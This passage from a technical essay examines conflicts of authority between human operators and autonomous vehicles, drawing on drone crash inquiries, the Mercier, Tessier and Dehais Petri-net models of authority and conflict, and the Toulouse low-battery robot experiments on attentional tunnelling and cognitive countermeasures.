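Markey's office sees this as evidence that the cars depend on people, since they stop operating until the connection returns. That is only partly convincing, because a company that can't contact the passenger may stop a car that could drive on. The office's stronger objection is that the plan assumes the car can reach a safe place without guidance, when it may have requested guidance because it couldn't work out where to go.

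A vehicle that can lose its operator must be able to reach safety alone from anywhere on its mission. Links tend to fail in tunnels, in remote valleys and during disasters, all situations where an operator's help would be useful. A lost-link procedure protects only against the operator's absence, so it won't help if the software fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Decisions that can wait

Many decisions a vehicle faces unfold over minutes. Aurora cites an unusual road closure as a case where a truck benefits from human judgment. Motional describes a car at a blocked pickup area, where a remote worker might suggest two lane changes to get around the queue. Its cars usually request such help while stationary or moving very slowly, so a worker who takes a few seconds to think delays the passenger slightly but does not reduce the safety margin.

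An operator also has time to decide whether to call off a drone mission. Suppose a search drone has 20 minutes of battery, needs eight to get home and keeps two in reserve. If the weather worsens, its operator has ten minutes to weigh the chance of finding someone against the risk of losing the drone. The operator may have spoken to the rescue team or seen a forecast that the drone's software lacks. If no decision comes within the ten minutes, the drone can turn back, so its return doesn't depend on a fast answer.

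The kinds of decisions that need a person can change quickly. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. These are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

The Austin school bus case showed that having enough time doesn't guarantee a good answer. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the worker an outdated picture, but a delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the mistake, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. Waymo told the senator that it judges its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to hurry even when the car can safely wait.

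## When operator and vehicle command the same resource

An attentive operator with plenty of time can still cause a crash by giving a command that conflicts with what the vehicle is already doing. This seems to have happened to Watchkeeper WK050, a British Army drone, on June 13, 2018, at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth.

The Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of about 11 metres that takes off and lands by itself. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019), a Watchkeeper designated WK050 touched down beyond its planned landing point, and its computer failed to register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the drone automatically aborted the landing, powered up its engine and climbed for another attempt. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres up. It glided over a road and hit a tree near a school,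 900 metres past its planned landing point. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* (2018), a database entry that users can edit, records that nobody was hurt.

The drone needed its engine for the go-around, but the pilot's command cut it at 12 metres, leaving the drone with no thrust and very little height. Cutting the engine is a sensible way to stop a drone that is still rolling along the runway, and a pilot who has just watched one touch down and then speed up might well think of doing it.

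Forces News also reports that, in the investigators' view, the drone would have completed its go-around, and could then have tried to land again, if the crew had taken control. The crew did intervene, and the go-around was automatic, so its sentence almost certainly lacks a "not". If so, this was a false override. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the investigation report with redactions, partly to protect the commercial interests of a contractor that had supplied technical details.

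### An override that removed a safeguard

Another Watchkeeper, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on November 2, 2015, after its crew switched off the software's ability to abort a landing.

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes a drone whose crew can only send commands to the onboard computer, which moves the control surfaces. During an approach, the computer monitors the drone's position, height, speed and equipment, and aborts the approach if something is out of limits. The inquiry lists 21 causes of an abort, 12 of which the crew can override individually. A separate command, Master Override, disables every cause except an abort by the crew themselves.

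The cloud base that afternoon was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The ground equipment that normally guides the landing had failed, so the drone had to land using GPS. Cloud triggers false warnings that the drone is too close to the ground, so the crew overrode that check, as their reference cards instructed. (A known fault had swapped two of the overrides, so this one was labelled "altitude deviation".) The drone still aborted its first two approaches. Before the third, the crew selected Master Override.

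The drone descended normally until it was 23 feet above the runway. Then its tail surfaces moved, its nose dropped to 35 degrees below level, and it hit the ground just over 100 metres short of its touchdown point.

The design suggests why. The Watchkeeper's flight computer infers a touchdown from a particular combination of vertical acceleration and nose-down rotation, because the wheels have no switch to detect one. It normally checks for this combination only within a metre of the ground. Under Master Override, if the laser altimeters fail or disagree late in the approach, the computer ignores them and starts checking at a height of 20 metres. Once it registers a landing, it pushes the nose down to press the front wheel onto the runway.

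At 23 feet (seven metres), WK006 was far too high for the normal test but well within the wider one. The override therefore probably let the computer register a landing in mid-air and move on to the next step. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) blames the software in its headline. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* reports that the head of the safety authority no longer considered the Watchkeeper an all-weather aircraft after two crashes caused by bad weather and software flaws.

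The crew may not have needed to force a landing. The inquiry says that Master Override is recommended when going round again would increase the risk to life. WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. The forecast 40% chance of fog later in the afternoon gave the crew some reason to hurry, but they had time to talk. The officer who had authorised the flight was with them in the control station. A later part of the inquiry, Defence Safety Authority (2016), found that he didn't put on a headset and so couldn't fully discuss the problem or assess their plan.

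The Watchkeeper's landing test has also failed without the crew being unlucky. In 2014 another of the drones, on final approach to West Wales Airport, wrongly registered a landing and pitched into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. WK050's computer made the opposite error and missed a real landing. The inquiry describes a design in which the computer aborts if it doesn't register a landing in time, and the abort puts the drone into take-off mode, which fits what WK050 did. A stricter test would register fewer false landings but miss more real ones, and an operator deciding how readily to intervene faces the same trade-off.

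### Commands that nobody meant to give

In June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat during a US Navy test when an inadvertent command started the drone boat's engine. Reuters reported that the drone boat accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

The origin of the command is disputed, and the best remedy partly depends on it. If a person sent it by mistake, the control screen should probably require a second confirmation before starting an engine, but that would not help if the software sent it. A boat under tow does not need its own engine, so the towing crew could set and check a physical cut-off, which would protect them in both cases.

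A handover between two control stations can also produce a command that nobody intended. On April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone on border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the pilot's console had locked up, so he transferred control to the console beside it, which a colleague had been using to operate the camera. After the transfer, the lever that had adjusted the camera's iris controlled the fuel valve instead, and it was in a position that shut off the engine.

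The pilot didn't use the checklist, which required him to match the positions of the controls before switching. He then noticed that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. He shut down the link so that the drone would begin its lost-link procedure and climb to a safe altitude, but it had no engine power and couldn't climb.

The NTSB named the failure to use the checklist as part of the probable cause, and repeated console lock-ups that nobody had fixed as a contributing factor. The design also deserves much of the blame. A lever that switches from adjusting a picture to stopping an engine, without moving, is a change that a hurried pilot could easily miss, and a pilot whose console has just frozen is likely to be hurrying. Software could have compared the two sets of levers and refused the transfer until they matched.

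### A plan as a graph of needs

To detect clashes like these, software needs a record of what each task depends on. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) proposed building this record from the vehicle's plan. The vehicle's planning software already works out which conditions each task requires and which it produces. By matching these, the vehicle can turn its plan into a resource graph, a diagram in which each item is a resource and each arrow means that one resource needs another.

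For a ground robot driving to a waypoint, the graph has two layers:

| Resource | Needs |
|---|---|
| Reaching the waypoint (the goal) | The robot's navigation task |
| The robot's navigation task | Energy, a known position, the steering, a safe distance from obstacles |

Goals and tasks count as resources here too. Treating them the same way as a battery lets the software trace the effects of a loss. If the robot loses its position, the navigation task fails, and so does the goal that needs it. If the battery also powers a camera, the graph shows that a low battery puts the pictures at risk as well as the journey.

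The graph changes whenever the plan does. When the operator steps in, the software adds the operator's task to the graph and draws arrows to whatever that task needs. Two tasks may then need the same resource.

### Three rights over a resource

Whether that is a problem depends partly on who has authority over the resource. In the 2010 paper, authority consists of three rights that one party can have relative to another:

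- **Access** is the right to include the resource in a plan and use it.
- **Preemption** is the right to take the resource from the other party whenever it is needed.
- **Guaranteed control** is the assurance that, once a party holds the resource, the other can't take it away.

One party can be guaranteed control of a resource only if the other can't preempt it. If the operator can take over the steering at any time, for example, the robot can't have guaranteed control of it. Giving one party more authority over a resource therefore reduces the other's.

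Mercier and colleagues set out four ways of dividing these rights. Here they are for a robot's steering:

| Robot's rights | Operator's rights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Only the operator can steer |
| Access | All three | The robot steers until the operator wants to |
| Access and guaranteed control | Access and guaranteed control | Whoever is steering continues, and the other waits |
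| Access and preemption | Access and preemption | Each can take the steering from the other at any time |

In the third row, mutual access, neither party can preempt the other, so the one without the steering has to wait until the other releases it. Mercier and colleagues call this cooperation, which seems a little generous, because if the robot is steering toward a hole that only the operator can see, the operator can't take over to stop it from falling in.

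When there are two resources, the operator and the vehicle can also end up waiting for each other forever. Suppose an operator holds the radio channel until the drone releases its camera, but the drone holds the camera until it has sent its pictures over that channel. Neither can continue, even though both are following the rules.

The fourth row is mutual preemption, which Mercier and colleagues call competition. Each party can take the steering back from the other, so neither can keep it. In the tree example, the operator and the robot could take the steering from each other every half second, and the vehicle could still hit the tree. Giving both parties more authority can therefore leave neither in control of the vehicle.

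Every pair of parties needs its own arrangement for each resource they share. A drone with three human pilots has four parties and six pairs. If they share 20 resources, the designers have to settle 120 arrangements, and it would be easy to get one wrong. For example, the WK050 pilot could preempt the engine at any time, so the automatic go-around was not guaranteed to keep the thrust it needed.

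### Two types of conflict

Mercier and colleagues define a conflict as an undesired state of a resource, and distinguish two types.

A destruction conflict occurs when a resource disappears while a task is using it. The cause may be a broken part, a software error or the failure of another task. At Nogales, the lever cut off the fuel that the drone needed to fly. An operator who drives a robot too close to a wall also destroys a resource, the safe distance that the navigation task needs.

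A preemption conflict occurs when two parties try to use a non-shareable resource at once. A resource is non-shareable if only one party can use it at a time. Steering is non-shareable, but a map is shareable because the operator and the robot can both read it without interfering with each other.

Either type of conflict can lead to the other. The conflict over WK050's engine began as preemption and became destruction when the engine stopped, because the go-around required it. In an experiment by Mercier and colleagues, a robot began returning to base because its battery was failing, while its operator was still steering it by hand. A destruction conflict over energy had led to a preemption conflict over steering.

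Their main worked example begins with the robot driving itself to a waypoint, so its navigation task has control of the steering. The operator then unexpectedly moves a joystick to change the robot's heading. The software infers that the operator has started a manual navigation task and adds that task to the graph. It can't add a destination, because only the operator knows it.

The operator's new task needs the steering, and the operator has the right to preempt it, so the software gives that task the steering. But the robot's own task hasn't ended and still needs the steering too. The graph now shows two tasks using a resource that can't be shared, so the software registers a preemption conflict. It can then look for a new plan, which may involve changing who has authority.

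This method is useful because it can detect a conflict even when both plans are sensible. The software has to establish only that both tasks require the steering and that the steering can't serve both, so it doesn't need to judge whether the operator is right.

### Petri nets

Mercier and colleagues represent each resource with a Petri net, a diagram that shows which events are possible in a system and what each one changes.

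A Petri net has places, usually drawn as circles, which represent conditions such as "the steering is free". A dot called a token marks a place whose condition currently holds. It also has transitions, usually drawn as bars, which represent events. Arrows lead from places into a transition and from the transition to other places.

A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow into it contains a token. When it fires, it removes a token from each of those places and adds one to each place its outgoing arrows lead to. The arrangement of tokens at any moment, called the marking, describes the state of the whole system.

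A simple net for steering might have four places: steering free, robot steering, operator idle and operator steering. At the start, there are tokens in "steering free" and "operator idle". The robot can take the steering only if it is free, and gives the token back when it finishes. Suppose the same rule applies to the operator. From this start, the net can reach only three markings:

1. The steering is free and the operator is idle.
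2. The robot is steering and the operator is idle.
3. The operator is steering.

In none of them are both parties steering, so the design rules out that conflict.

Suppose the designers connect the joystick directly to the wheels, so that the operator can start steering whether or not the steering is free. In the net, this deletes the arrows between the operator's transitions and "steering free". If the robot is steering when the operator moves the joystick, both "robot steering" and "operator steering" contain tokens. That marking is a preemption conflict, and a program that lists every reachable marking would find it before anyone built the robot.

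Examining every marking is difficult because the number of markings grows very quickly as resources are added. Twenty independent resources with four markings each have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Mercier and colleagues reduce the work by using one standard net for every resource, whether a battery or a permission, so they have to examine only that net's markings, with the starting conditions that suit each resource.

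### Finding conflicts as deadlocks

In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais use Petri nets to find a less visible kind of conflict. They model the person and the machine in a single net, then look for a deadlock, which here means part of the net is stuck because a transition can never fire.

They focus on knowledge conflicts, in which the two parties have the same aim but different information. For example, a pilot and an autopilot may both have a target altitude of 5,000 feet. If one has a reading of 4,000 feet and the other a reading of 6,000, the first will climb and the second will descend.

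#### The airliner that kept climbing

The first case comes from the autopilot of the MD-88, a crewed airliner. When the pilot sets a target altitude, this arms a function meant to stop the aircraft from climbing past it. As the aircraft nears the target, the autopilot enters a capture mode that gradually levels it off. Entering this mode also disarms the function, because it has served its purpose.

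In the case that Pizziol and colleagues model, the pilot then selected a different mode, which holds a constant rate of climb, and this cancelled the capture. The autopilot could hold the target altitude only if the function was armed or the capture mode was active, and now neither was true. The aircraft climbed past the target altitude, and the pilot's reaction was "Oops, it didn't arm".

In the net, the transition to holding the altitude needs a token in one of two places. The autopilot emptied the first when it began to level off, and the pilot emptied the second by changing mode, so the autopilot's side of the net is stuck. Both actions were allowed, but together they removed the protection the pilot expected.

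#### The drone that skipped a waypoint

The second case happened by accident in July 2011, while the French aerospace laboratory Onera was testing an unmanned helicopter called Ressac. The helicopter was supposed to fly to three waypoints in order. One pilot worked at the ground station and another in the field. A third, the safety pilot, could cut off the automation with a switch and fly the helicopter by hand. Ressac's software could not detect the switch's position.

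It began to rain during the first leg, and the safety pilot took over to land. On the way down, he happened to fly over the first waypoint.

| Event | Software's current leg | Team's current leg |
|---|---|---|
| Ressac flies towards the first waypoint | First | First |
| It rains, and the safety pilot takes over | First | Procedure stopped |
| Ressac passes over the first waypoint | Second | Procedure stopped |
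| The rain ends, and the safety pilot restores automatic flight | Second | First |

Ressac then set off for the second waypoint. The operators had expected it to head for the first, so they took this for a failure and began to panic. Pizziol and colleagues report that none of the dozen or so other people on the test team correctly interpreted what the helicopter was doing either.

There was a mismatch at this handover too, but it was in a plan rather than a lever. The safety pilot had taken the controls and given them back as the rules allowed, so nobody was competing for them. A check for two users of one resource would have found nothing wrong once automatic flight resumed.

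In the net, the team's procedure moves to the second leg when the software signals that it has reached the first waypoint. That signal came while the procedure was stopped, so it had no effect, and it would never come again. The transition to the second leg was therefore dead, which a program can detect without a definition of a waypoint. For a program to look for disagreements directly, its designers would have to list every pair of beliefs that could conflict, which Pizziol and colleagues consider hardly possible.

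Pizziol and colleagues trace the problem to what they call a hidden transition, a change that one party makes and the other doesn't see. Designers can remove it by requiring both parties to make the change together, or by having the system inform the other party. Informing is less certain to work when the other party is human, because a person can miss or misread a message. They therefore mark a person's state as uncertain after a message instead of assuming the person has understood it.

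Deadlocks are only a partial guide to danger, because a transition can also be dead when its job is done. Once a drone has completed its last leg, for instance, no transitions are left to fire, but there is no conflict. Someone therefore has to specify which transitions must remain possible, and when. Pizziol and colleagues also built their nets for two cases whose outcomes they already knew, which shows that the method can describe such conflicts but not how many it would find in advance or how often it would raise a false alarm. They left detection during a real flight to later work.

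### Who disrupts whose plan

The 2008 paper by Mercier and colleagues sorts conflicts by who caused them and whose plan they affect. Besides the operator and the agent, it includes the external world and procedures, meaning rules set by designers or regulators. The rows show the source of the disruption and the columns show what it disrupts:

| | Operator | Agent | External world | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
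| **Operator** | Contradictory orders | A priority order that contradicts the agent's plan | An order that is physically impossible | A violation, deliberate or not |
| **Agent** | A priority action that contradicts the operator's | A failure | A plan that doesn't match the measurements | A violation, with or without the operator's permission |
| **External world** | Makes the operator's action invalid | Makes the agent's plan or action invalid | – | A violation |
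| **Procedures** | Change while the operator follows them | Change while the agent follows them | Don't suit the situation | Contradict each other |

WK050 belongs in the first row, under "Agent", because the pilot's order to cut the engine contradicted the drone's plan to go round. Nogales starts in the same row, under "Procedures", with the skipped checklist. The table also includes conflicts between an operator's own orders. For example, an operator might send a drone north, forget having done so, and then order it to photograph something in the south.

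This classification is useful because it points to different remedies. If the operator has ordered something impossible, the software can display why the order can't be carried out. If a procedure doesn't suit the situation, somebody needs permission to depart from it, since explaining it again won't help.

Sorting a conflict requires knowing where it came from, so the 2008 scheme labels every resource with what produced it, when, and on whose behalf. A manual steering task might be labeled as coming from the operator, through the control screen, at 11:42. Such labels on every engine command could help settle disputes like the one over the Navy's drone boat, if the system recorded them correctly.

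An accident can also fit several cells of the table. In the Ressac case, rain disrupted the plan, the safety pilot's detour changed the software's next move, and that move contradicted what the team expected. Each step has its own cell, but choosing just one would hide how each step led to the next.

### What the models miss

The software can detect the operator's inputs but not the intent behind them. In the joystick example, an operator who pushes left might be avoiding a puddle, looking for a better view, or driving home, or might have knocked the joystick with an elbow. The model detects the same conflict in all four cases. Mercier and colleagues suggest comparing the operator's inputs with known procedures to guess the goal, but this is least likely to work in a strange situation, when an operator is most likely to improvise.

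A model also can't detect a conflict over a resource that its designers left out. A graph for the Predator B could include fuel but omit the position of a camera lever on another console. It would then show the loss of fuel only after the engine had stopped. Ressac's software had the same problem because its model omitted the safety pilot's switch. Accidents are a good way to discover such omissions, but they cause expensive damage.

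False information causes a different problem, because a plan based on it can be consistent and still wrong. If WK006's computer did register a landing in mid-air, its next step followed correctly from that mistake. The tail was available and nobody else was trying to use it, so a graph built from the computer's own data would have shown no conflict. To catch this kind of error, a vehicle needs an independent measurement, such as a working altimeter or a switch in the wheels, and a rule that stops it from acting when that measurement disagrees with its other data.

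The preemption test can also flag harmless conflicts. In every ordinary takeover, including one that prevents a collision, the operator and the vehicle briefly both command the steering. If the software alerted the operator each time, most alerts would be useless, and the operator would probably respond to them as the drone pilots did to unreliable alarms. The software also needs a way to identify which conflicts threaten the mission or anyone's safety.

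A basic Petri net represents the order of events but not distances or times. Cutting a drone's engine at 12 metres sent it gliding across a road and into a tree. Doing so just after takeoff would probably have caused a hard landing, but a basic net represents both events as the same transition. Designers can add a separate place for each range of heights, but they have to know beforehand which heights matter, and each added place gives them more markings to check.

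## How a conflict narrows the operator's attention

Software can detect a conflict over the steering, but the operator still has to notice it and work out its cause. Researchers in Toulouse staged such a conflict with a real ground robot, and most participants never found out why the robot kept driving away from them.

### The low-battery experiment

For *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (2012), Dehais, Causse and colleagues recruited 13 French defence staff with experience of operating robots. Each participant sat in a closed room and supervised a robot outdoors through a screen that showed a panoramic video, a map and several small status displays. The robot could drive itself, but participants could take over the steering by moving the joystick and give it back by letting go.

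The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area, looked for a metal target and then prompted the participant to take over and compare the short messages on the target's two sides. The participant had to drive carefully because the messages were readable only from within 1.5 metres. During this task, an experimenter triggered a simulated low battery, and the robot started back to base by the shortest route.

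The battery icon on the screen turned orange, with "Low battery" below it. The mode display switched to "Supervised" and flashed twice, and the mission display switched to "Back to base". Participants knew what these changes meant because the researchers had explained four possible faults and had everyone practise handling each one once. The rule for a low battery was to let the robot go home immediately.

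Nine of the 13 operators kept trying to identify the target. The robot rolled away whenever they released the joystick, so they took over again and drove it back. Afterwards they said its behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the three changes. The other four noticed the fault and let the robot go.

Psychologists call this perseveration, which means continuing a task after events have made it pointless or dangerous. The override was also a mistake, because the robot should have gone home.

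### Several papers, probably one sample

The group published this experiment several times with slightly different numbers. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) and *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) also describe a second test, in which participants received a special message about the battery.

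| Paper | Persisted without the message | Released control with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Mercier and colleagues, 2010 | 10 of 14 | 10 of 12 |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2011 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2012 | 9 of 13 | – |
| Tessier and Dehais, 2012 | 9 of 13 | 9 of 11 |

Adding these rows together would almost certainly count the same people several times. None of the papers states that the samples overlap, but in each, exactly four people understood the conflict without the message. The ages in the 13-person sample match those of the 12-person sample plus one 23-year-old. The gaze totals also match if the extra person persisted and looked at three areas of the screen. Years of education don't fit, because they vary less among the 13 than adding one person to the 12 would allow. That could be a misprint, or the samples could differ by more than one person.

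The safest reading is that about 14 people faced the conflict without the message and about ten of them persisted. With so few people, the true rate is very uncertain. If nine out of 13 persisted, the rate is 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 87%.

### From a blocked goal to a missed explanation

The researchers also measured heart rate and eye movements. These are the 2012 paper's averages for the period after the battery warning:

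| | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.77 beats per minute | 3.21 beats per minute |
| Share of gaze time on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Areas looked at, out of nine | 3.11 | 7.75 |
| People who looked at the battery display | 0 | 4 |

Dehais and colleagues propose that the conflict itself narrowed the participants' attention. The robot blocks a goal that matters to the operator, who responds with more effort and becomes stressed. Stress and effort concentrate the operator's gaze on the display needed for the task, in this case the video. The operator therefore misses the explanation for the robot's behaviour, which is on another part of the screen. The robot then seems to be misbehaving, which gives the operator a reason to fight it harder. Tessier and Dehais call this a vicious circle.

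Commitment to the goal may make this narrowing worse, because people find a goal harder to give up the longer they have pursued it. These participants had spent most of the mission getting to the target.

This narrowing of attention is called attentional tunnelling. *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) uses Christopher Wickens's definition, which is attending to one source of information, explanation or goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from neglecting the others. An operator steering a robot around a metal target has to watch the video, and under this definition, doing so becomes tunnelling only when something else on the screen matters more.

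The measurements fit this mechanism but don't establish it. Participants who let the robot go had stopped steering, so they no longer needed the video and had less reason to be tense. Their lower heart rates and wider gaze could therefore be effects of the decision as well as causes of it.

The narrowing also started before the conflict. Among those who persisted, the share of gaze on the video rose through every stage of the mission. After the battery warning it rose again, and they looked at fewer areas than before, which suggests that the conflict narrowed their attention further. But every participant received the warning, so we don't know how much their gaze would have narrowed during another 50 seconds of steering without it.

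The four who understood had seemed calmer and looked around more from early in the mission. Dehais and colleagues suggest that such differences could predict who will resist tunnelling. Four people are too few to test this, and the researchers ran no statistical tests on them.

### Looking at a warning without understanding it

The individual results published by Mercier and colleagues show that some participants persisted even though they had looked at the warnings. Of the ten who persisted, seven had looked at one or more of the three alerts. Two had looked at both "Supervised" and "Back to base" and still didn't understand what the robot was doing after 50 seconds.

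The four participants who did understand took between 6 and 35 seconds, and all of them had looked at the battery display and at least one other alert. The battery display gave the reason for the robot's behaviour, while the other alerts only described what it was doing, so a participant who saw just one of these had to work out the rest while steering.

(One of the ten did look at the battery display, although the 2012 paper reports that none of its nine did. That person may be the one missing from the later sample.)

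An operator can glance at a display and still fail to notice a warning on it if they are thinking about how to get around the target. These alerts were also easy to miss because they made no sound, the mode display flashed only twice, and "Back to base" appeared in green, which people usually associate with everything being fine.

Poor design could explain part of the result. In *Improving situation awareness of a single human operator*, Aubert, Corjon and colleagues (2010) evaluated a control screen for the ISAE robot with much the same layout. Seven people, four of them experts, looked for usability problems during a mission. They reported that mode changes were hard to notice and interpret, and that the screen did little to direct attention to the right place at the right time.

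In a second test with seven new people, five couldn't mark the robot's position on a map. They had never checked the screen that displayed it, because they were mostly watching the video. The participants noticed state changes on the main screen but had trouble explaining their consequences. This closely resembles what happened in the battery experiment.

Aubert and colleagues proposed a new screen that would rank alerts by urgency, hide minor ones and show on a timeline when a vehicle wouldn't have enough battery to finish its mission, but they hadn't yet tested it with users. If a clearer screen would have prevented most of the perseveration, the experiment measured the quality of the interface as much as a weakness in people.

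### Taking the video away

Another alarm may not help an operator who is already missing three. The Toulouse researchers instead tried a cognitive countermeasure, which briefly removes the information the operator is concentrating on and replaces it with an explanation. They first developed the idea for aircraft pilots, as Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron describe in *GHOST*.

In the robot experiment, the video disappeared for one second. For the next three seconds, the participant saw a message in its place that the battery was failing and the robot was returning to base. The video came back with the message over it for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

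Ten of 12 participants gave up control at once. Another did so after 26 seconds, and the last was still steering when the test ended after 50 seconds. The researchers later excluded one person because of a problem with the eye tracker. If that person was one of the ten, then nine of the remaining 11 gave up control at once and ten did so eventually, which would explain why the three papers report different figures.

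The message also changed where people looked. After the battery failed, the group that received the message spent 60% of their gaze time on the video, compared with 91% for the group that didn't. Their heart rates were 1.55 beats per minute above resting, compared with 11.48. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because most people who received the message had stopped driving and the video was missing for part of the time.

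Their first eye movement is more informative. Nine of the 11 looked away from the video area during the second when it was blank, before any message appeared. Five looked at the battery display, three at the mission display and one at the map. So removing the video seemed to free their attention, and most of them looked at useful information.

#### Was there a proper control group?

The papers differ on how the test was set up. Mercier and colleagues, like Tessier and Dehais, call it a second experiment, which suggests that the researchers ran it later with new people. Dehais and colleagues report in their 2011 paper that they randomly assigned 23 participants to a group that received the message or a control group that did not.

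This matters because participants in a later experiment might differ in experience, or the researchers might have become better at training them. If the assignment was random, the result is fairly strong for such a small study. Ten of 11 people made the right decision with the message, compared with four of 12 without it. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

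Even with a proper control group, the comparison can't show which part of the countermeasure worked. The countermeasure removed the video, but it also gave participants a plain sentence stating the cause and the robot's plan, which the control group had to piece together from three small displays. A third group that saw the sentence over uninterrupted video would have separated the two effects. If that group did just as well, removing the video would be unnecessary.

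The countermeasure also appeared at the same moment as the battery failure, before participants had spent half a minute fighting the robot. The test therefore shows that a good explanation can prevent a long conflict, but it provides much less evidence that an explanation can help an operator who is already in one.

### The two who kept driving

The two people who didn't release the robot immediately had looked at all three alerts and understood the message. They kept going because they thought they had time before the battery ran out.

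These operators knew what the robot was doing and disagreed with it, so this wasn't attentional tunnelling, and showing them the same message again would probably have achieved nothing. Dehais and colleagues report that pilots had done the same in an earlier flight simulator experiment, where two of the 13 who received a countermeasure continued their landing although they knew it was dangerous.

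The two robot operators broke the rule they had learned in training, but their reasoning made some sense. Suppose a robot has five minutes of battery left and needs two to get home. The operator can safely spend another 20 seconds reading a sign. If the robot has only two minutes and ten seconds left, the same 20 seconds will strand it. The message gave neither the remaining battery time nor the time needed to get home, so participants had to guess. A better message would give the latest time the robot can leave.

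### A robot that was always right

The experiment used one scenario, in which the correct response was always to obey the robot. The researchers included the other three faults only to make the low-battery fault less predictable, and none of the three would have put the operator in conflict with the robot.

A real battery sensor can be wrong. An operator who ignores a false warning and finishes the task has done well, but to an observer this looks like perseveration. Because the Toulouse robot never made a mistake, the results can't show whether the countermeasure helped people judge the robot's decision or just made them more obedient. More obedient operators would override the robot less often when it was right, but they would also miss some chances to correct its errors. Testing this would require some trials in which the robot gives an unqualified fault warning that other displays contradict.

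Surprise is another possible explanation for the original result. Dehais and colleagues point out that people with competing goals often miss the first failure of an automated system, and each participant faced only one failure. Operators who had already experienced several battery warnings might respond much better. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment indoors with smaller robots, more participants and a wider range of conflicts.

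Some evidence of the problem also comes from outside the laboratory, though from crewed aircraft. Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, attributed more than 40% of casualties in light aircraft crashes to attentional tunnelling. That percentage is probably a rough estimate, because investigators have to infer a pilot's attention after the fact, often without a survivor to interview.

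### Detecting a tunnelled operator

Blanking the screen of an operator who is paying proper attention would be a nuisance at best, so a system that uses countermeasures must detect when one is needed. One approach is to monitor the operator's body.

Tessier and Dehais describe a method that scores tunnelling from five measurements. Three concern the eyes: the share of time spent looking at the video, the number of areas looked at and how often the gaze moves between them. The other two are heart rate and its variability. Expert-written rules turn the eye measurements into a focus score and the heart measurements into a stress score, then combine both into the tunnelling score.

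Two participants illustrate this. The score of the one who tunnelled stayed high until the end of the mission, while the score of the one who understood the conflict fell to its lowest level within about ten seconds of the conflict ending. But both scores had already reached the highest level during manual steering, before the conflict began. A system that acted on the score alone would therefore have interrupted both people while they were doing what the mission required.

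The eye measurements also depend on knowing the layout of a particular screen. Regis and colleagues looked for signs that would work on any screen, using recordings from the same 23 people as the 2011 paper. Their software sorted eye movements into blinks, rapid jumps and pauses of different lengths. After the battery failed, the group without the countermeasure moved their eyes more slowly on average. The groups also differed in the time they spent on pauses shorter than 240 milliseconds and on pauses between 240 and 320 milliseconds. They did not differ significantly in the time they spent on rapid jumps or in their ratio of pauses to jumps.

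This comparison was between people who did and didn't receive the countermeasure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tunnelling. About a third of the group without the countermeasure had understood the conflict, and the blank screen alone would make anyone's eyes move. It is also much easier to find an average difference between two groups than to tell whether a particular operator is tunnelling at a given moment.

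Heart rate is less promising than eye tracking for live detection. Dehais and colleagues found it useful for analysing the experiment afterwards, but they warn that emotion affects it, it varies a lot between people, and changes are hard to detect over short periods. Eye tracking also shows which display has captured the operator's attention, so the system can put the message there.

Work on both problems has continued. *Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction* describes an experiment that collected data to train a machine-learning system. An eye tracker recorded the gaze of 13 people as they did a simulated pilot's job under different workloads. ISAE-SUPAERO's *flux publications open science* lists a 2020 paper, *Red Alert*, on another countermeasure for tunnelling.

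Tessier and Dehais do not report how often their methods would be wrong in a working control room, and neither do Regis and colleagues. If attentional tunnelling is rare, even a fairly accurate detector could give mostly false alarms.

Each false alarm would take away the operator's video for four seconds. Losing the video did no harm in Toulouse, where the robot stopped, but a remotely driven car at 50 km/h would travel 56 metres in that time. Dehais and colleagues accept that removing information can be dangerous and recommend it only as a last resort, in very hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed.

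A vehicle may not need to measure its operator's mental state to avoid this particular conflict. The robot's software had data showing that the battery was low, that the robot was about to drive home and that someone was holding the joystick. That was enough to justify an explanation. In the experiment, the battery failure alone triggered the message, with no input from the eye tracker or heart monitor.

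## Deciding whose command prevails

A conflict can continue even when the vehicle's message is clear. Two of the Toulouse operators understood why the robot was going home but kept driving because they thought they had time. If the disagreement remains after an explanation, either one command has to prevail or the vehicle has to combine the two.

Designers can choose from four main rules. The table applies them to the tree example, with the operator steering left and the vehicle steering right.

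| Rule | What the wheels do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The operator always wins | Turn left | There may be a hole on the left |
| The vehicle wins within set limits | Turn left, unless the vehicle calculates that this would breach a limit | The calculation or the limit may be wrong |
| Blending | Turn by a weighted average of the two commands | The average may be worse than either |
| Authority moves with circumstances | Follow whoever holds the stronger right at that moment | The operator may not know who that is |

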